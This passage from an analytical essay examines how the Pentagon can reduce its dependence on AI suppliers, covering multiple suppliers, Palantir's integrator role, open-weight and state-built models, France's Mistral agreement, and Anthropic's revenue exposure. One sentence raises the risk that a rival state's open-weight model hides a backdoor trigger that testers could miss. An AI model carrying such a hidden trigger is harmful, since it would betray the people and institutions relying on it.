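If three suppliers' troubles are unrelated, the chance that all three fail in the same year is only 0.1%. The total risk falls to 1 − (0.999 × 0.98), or about 2.1%. A fourth supplier lowers it only to about 2.0%. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the integrator, so spending money on a second integrator would reduce the risk far more than spending it on a fifth model.

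If there is also a 5% chance that one event makes every model unavailable at once, the risk rises to about 7%, and adding suppliers cannot bring it below 5%. These figures also assume that the spare models are ready to take over. If switching takes seven months, users could lose service for that long even though another supplier exists.

Suppliers can all fail at once if they place similar limits on their models. OpenAI has said that several other laboratories share its red lines, and companies train their models to refuse many of the same dangerous requests. A unit that needs help with a legal but alarming task, such as analysing a nerve agent, might be refused by all three models. Buying from more companies helps only if some of them train their models differently.

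Buying from several suppliers also weakens each supplier's power to restrain the government. When Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks, Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance could in practice have delayed a surveillance programme. With three suppliers, a ban can cause such a delay only if all three impose one. Diversification therefore addresses Hegseth's complaint about a private veto better than the designation did, and without punishing anybody. It also weakens what some people saw as a useful check on the executive.

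Governments can also make several suppliers' models unavailable at once. The Commerce Department's June order, which cut parts of the NSA off from Mythos 5, could as easily have covered models from several companies instead of one.

Buying from several suppliers also reduces dependence less when one model is far ahead. The NSA wanted Mythos because it was unusually good at finding software flaws, and an agency that needs the best tool for such a task can get it only from the leading supplier. Leads in AI tend to be short, and Michael said the ranking changed every month or even every week. But being six months behind can matter a great deal in a contest with a foreign intelligence service, even though a model that was the best six months ago is still good enough for most office work.

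### The integrator is harder to replace

The Pentagon has been relying more on Palantir while reducing its dependence on Anthropic. On 9 March Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the budget. The Pentagon then asked for $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, according to CSIS.

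All the combatant commands now use Maven. Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and that the Pentagon was extending it from intelligence and operations into logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgets, Defense One reported. The older systems were clumsy, but the military could fall back on them. Once it has shut them down and their operators have moved on, a Maven failure would affect planning and supply as well as targeting.

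In March, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said the company's products would "probably be integrated with other LLMs" besides Anthropic's. The ability to use other models helped the Pentagon remove Claude, but it also puts Palantir between the Pentagon and every model company. A general who wants to compare models in Maven has to use Palantir's tools.

Replacing Palantir would be much harder than replacing Claude. A new integrator would have to connect well over a hundred data sources, rebuild the screens that tens of thousands of people know how to use, and get the whole system approved for classified networks. Critics cited in *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) worry about security, oversight and lock-in when one company's platform holds so much military data. Supporters reply that Palantir's software works with systems the military already has, so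 it is quicker and cheaper to install than a new system.

Both are probably right. Palantir has also shown no sign of wanting to limit how the military uses its products, so a dispute like Anthropic's seems unlikely. The more realistic dangers are a steep price rise, a serious security breach, or a slow decline in quality that the Pentagon has to put up with because leaving would take years.

Stanley's buying policy adds to the problem. He said he would rather license software than own it, so that the supplier handles development and the Pentagon gets regular improvements. This is usually cheaper and brings better software, but the Pentagon's right to use the product ends with the licence. The Pentagon could license the software and still insist on owning the data, the prompts and the record of how the system's parts connect, all in formats that a competitor could read. It could also have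 one command run a rival integrator's system, at some extra cost, to find out whether a replacement is possible.

The Pentagon depends less on any single company for cloud hosting than it does on Palantir. It can choose from four large hosts, since Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle are all among the eight companies. Moving a model from one host to another still takes work and a new review.

### Holding the weights

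A more thorough remedy is to use a model that nobody can withdraw. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these "open-weight" models and run them privately. Grogan argues that such models give a government the most control, because once it has the weights it no longer depends on a supplier's policy, finances or staff. The Pentagon seems interested. In May, Michael called open-source AI "a new effort here at the department".

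Grogan's argument about withdrawal is convincing, but the government would still depend on the publisher for improvements, and the publisher might stop releasing weights or go out of business. There may also be no supplier to call if something goes wrong during an operation.

A bigger obstacle is that, according to Grogan, the leading open-weight models for reasoning come mostly from Chinese institutions. Congress has banned some Chinese AI products, including DeepSeek's, from defence use, and the fear of a hidden trigger in the weights is much more reasonable for a rival state's model than it was for Claude. Government testers can examine a model more closely when they have its weights, but they might still miss such a trigger. American open-weight models avoid most of this problem, and the agreement with Reflection may be a bet on them.

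Grogan also claims that open models have "reached frontier performance", citing DeepSeek-R1, which matched or beat OpenAI's o1 in January 2025. But proprietary companies kept releasing better models, and open-weight models in late 2026 are still some months behind. That gap is acceptable for summarising reports or searching regulations, so an agency could keep an open-weight model as an emergency backup for such work and buy the best proprietary model for everything else. If the supplier left, the agency would lose some quality but not the whole service.

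The government could also pay a company for a copy of its proprietary weights, under a contract that allows use for several years whatever happens between the two. But weights are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. Anthropic told the California court in March that it had spent more than $10 billion on training and running its models. A company with that much at stake would charge heavily for a copy or refuse to sell one.

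### Building a state model

A government that trained its own model would not depend on any supplier's terms, but the cost of doing so is disputed. In April 2024, Amodei said that training a frontier model cost about $100 million, and he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Grogan points to DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost less than $6 million, and concludes that such high costs were never technically necessary.

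That comparison is misleading. The DeepSeek figure covers only computing time for the successful training run, not earlier experiments, salaries or chip purchases. DeepSeek's model also matched an existing one, which is easier than building the first of its kind. A state that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to spend something closer to Amodei's figures, and do so again every year or so. Even at his low estimate of $5 billion, one training run would cost more than twice the combined 2027 budget request for Maven and the Joint Fires Network.

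Besides the cost, the Pentagon would have to compete for researchers with companies that pay far more. A state laboratory would also have no rival inside government to expose its mistakes, and the military might have to use its model even if commercial ones were much better. No outside company would be in a position to object to how the military used the model. Training a small model for one classified task, or retraining an open-weight model on secret data, is much more practical. Stanley plans something similar, with the Pentagon using its own data to customise commercial models and building special tools only where it has to.

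France has chosen a middle course between buying models abroad and building its own. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that publishes the weights of many of its models. The agreement gives the French forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and services, which run on infrastructure that France controls. A foreign government therefore cannot cut off the service directly, and Mistral would find it hard to withdraw a model already on French machines.

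The arrangement still relies heavily on one company, Mistral, which depends on imported chips. If Mistral's models fell far behind American ones, French officers would face the choice that Michael described in September, between a worse tool and a new supplier. But for a country without its own OpenAI or Google, it may be reasonable to accept a slightly weaker domestic model to avoid depending on Washington. The United States has less need to accept a weaker model, because its leading suppliers are already American.

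### What exclusion costs a supplier

Suppliers also depend on the government, though the 2026 dispute suggests that the largest ones depend on it less than the Pentagon may have expected. In March, Anthropic's executives told the court that the designation had put "hundreds of millions" of dollars in expected revenue for that year at risk, and that the loss could reach billions if contractors broadly cut ties. One customer had paused a $15 million deal. Two financial firms would not sign deals worth a combined $80 million unless they could cancel unilaterally, according to *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*.

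These examples add up to $95 million, a small fraction of the larger estimate, and that money was delayed rather than lost. Financial firms are not usually defence contractors, so the formal designation would hardly have affected them. These firms were presumably reacting to Hegseth's much broader post, or to the risk of being tied to a company that the president had attacked.

Anthropic's later results make the most alarming forecasts look too high. In March it had reported all-time sales of more than $5 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it took in $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He considered that growth disappointing but blamed stronger competitors, unpopular models and possibly the season. Anthropic might still have grown faster without the dispute, and Lin's injunction protected it from most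 of the measures after the first month.

On 26 October Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must publish before they first sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute however the lawsuits end. Customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts, as the two financial firms had. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) also lists lost revenue and business disruption among the risks.

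In court, Anthropic had a reason to choose high estimates because it wanted to show urgent and serious harm. In a share prospectus, companies list every risk they can think of because investors may sue over one they left out. The actual customer deals are better evidence than either set of warnings.

The Pentagon's own spending gave it little leverage. Anthropic's award had a ceiling of $200 million, little more than one day's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Ending the contract would have hurt the company's pride and its influence over military AI much more than its finances. This may help explain why Hegseth made a far more serious threat to its business with every defence contractor.

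A smaller supplier would be in a much weaker position to refuse contract terms. For a start-up like Reflection, a Pentagon contract could be a large part of its income and its best advertisement to other customers. Buying from several suppliers increases this imbalance, because the Pentagon can drop any one of them more easily. The companies most able to refuse a term are therefore the few with so much commercial business that they hardly need the military's money.
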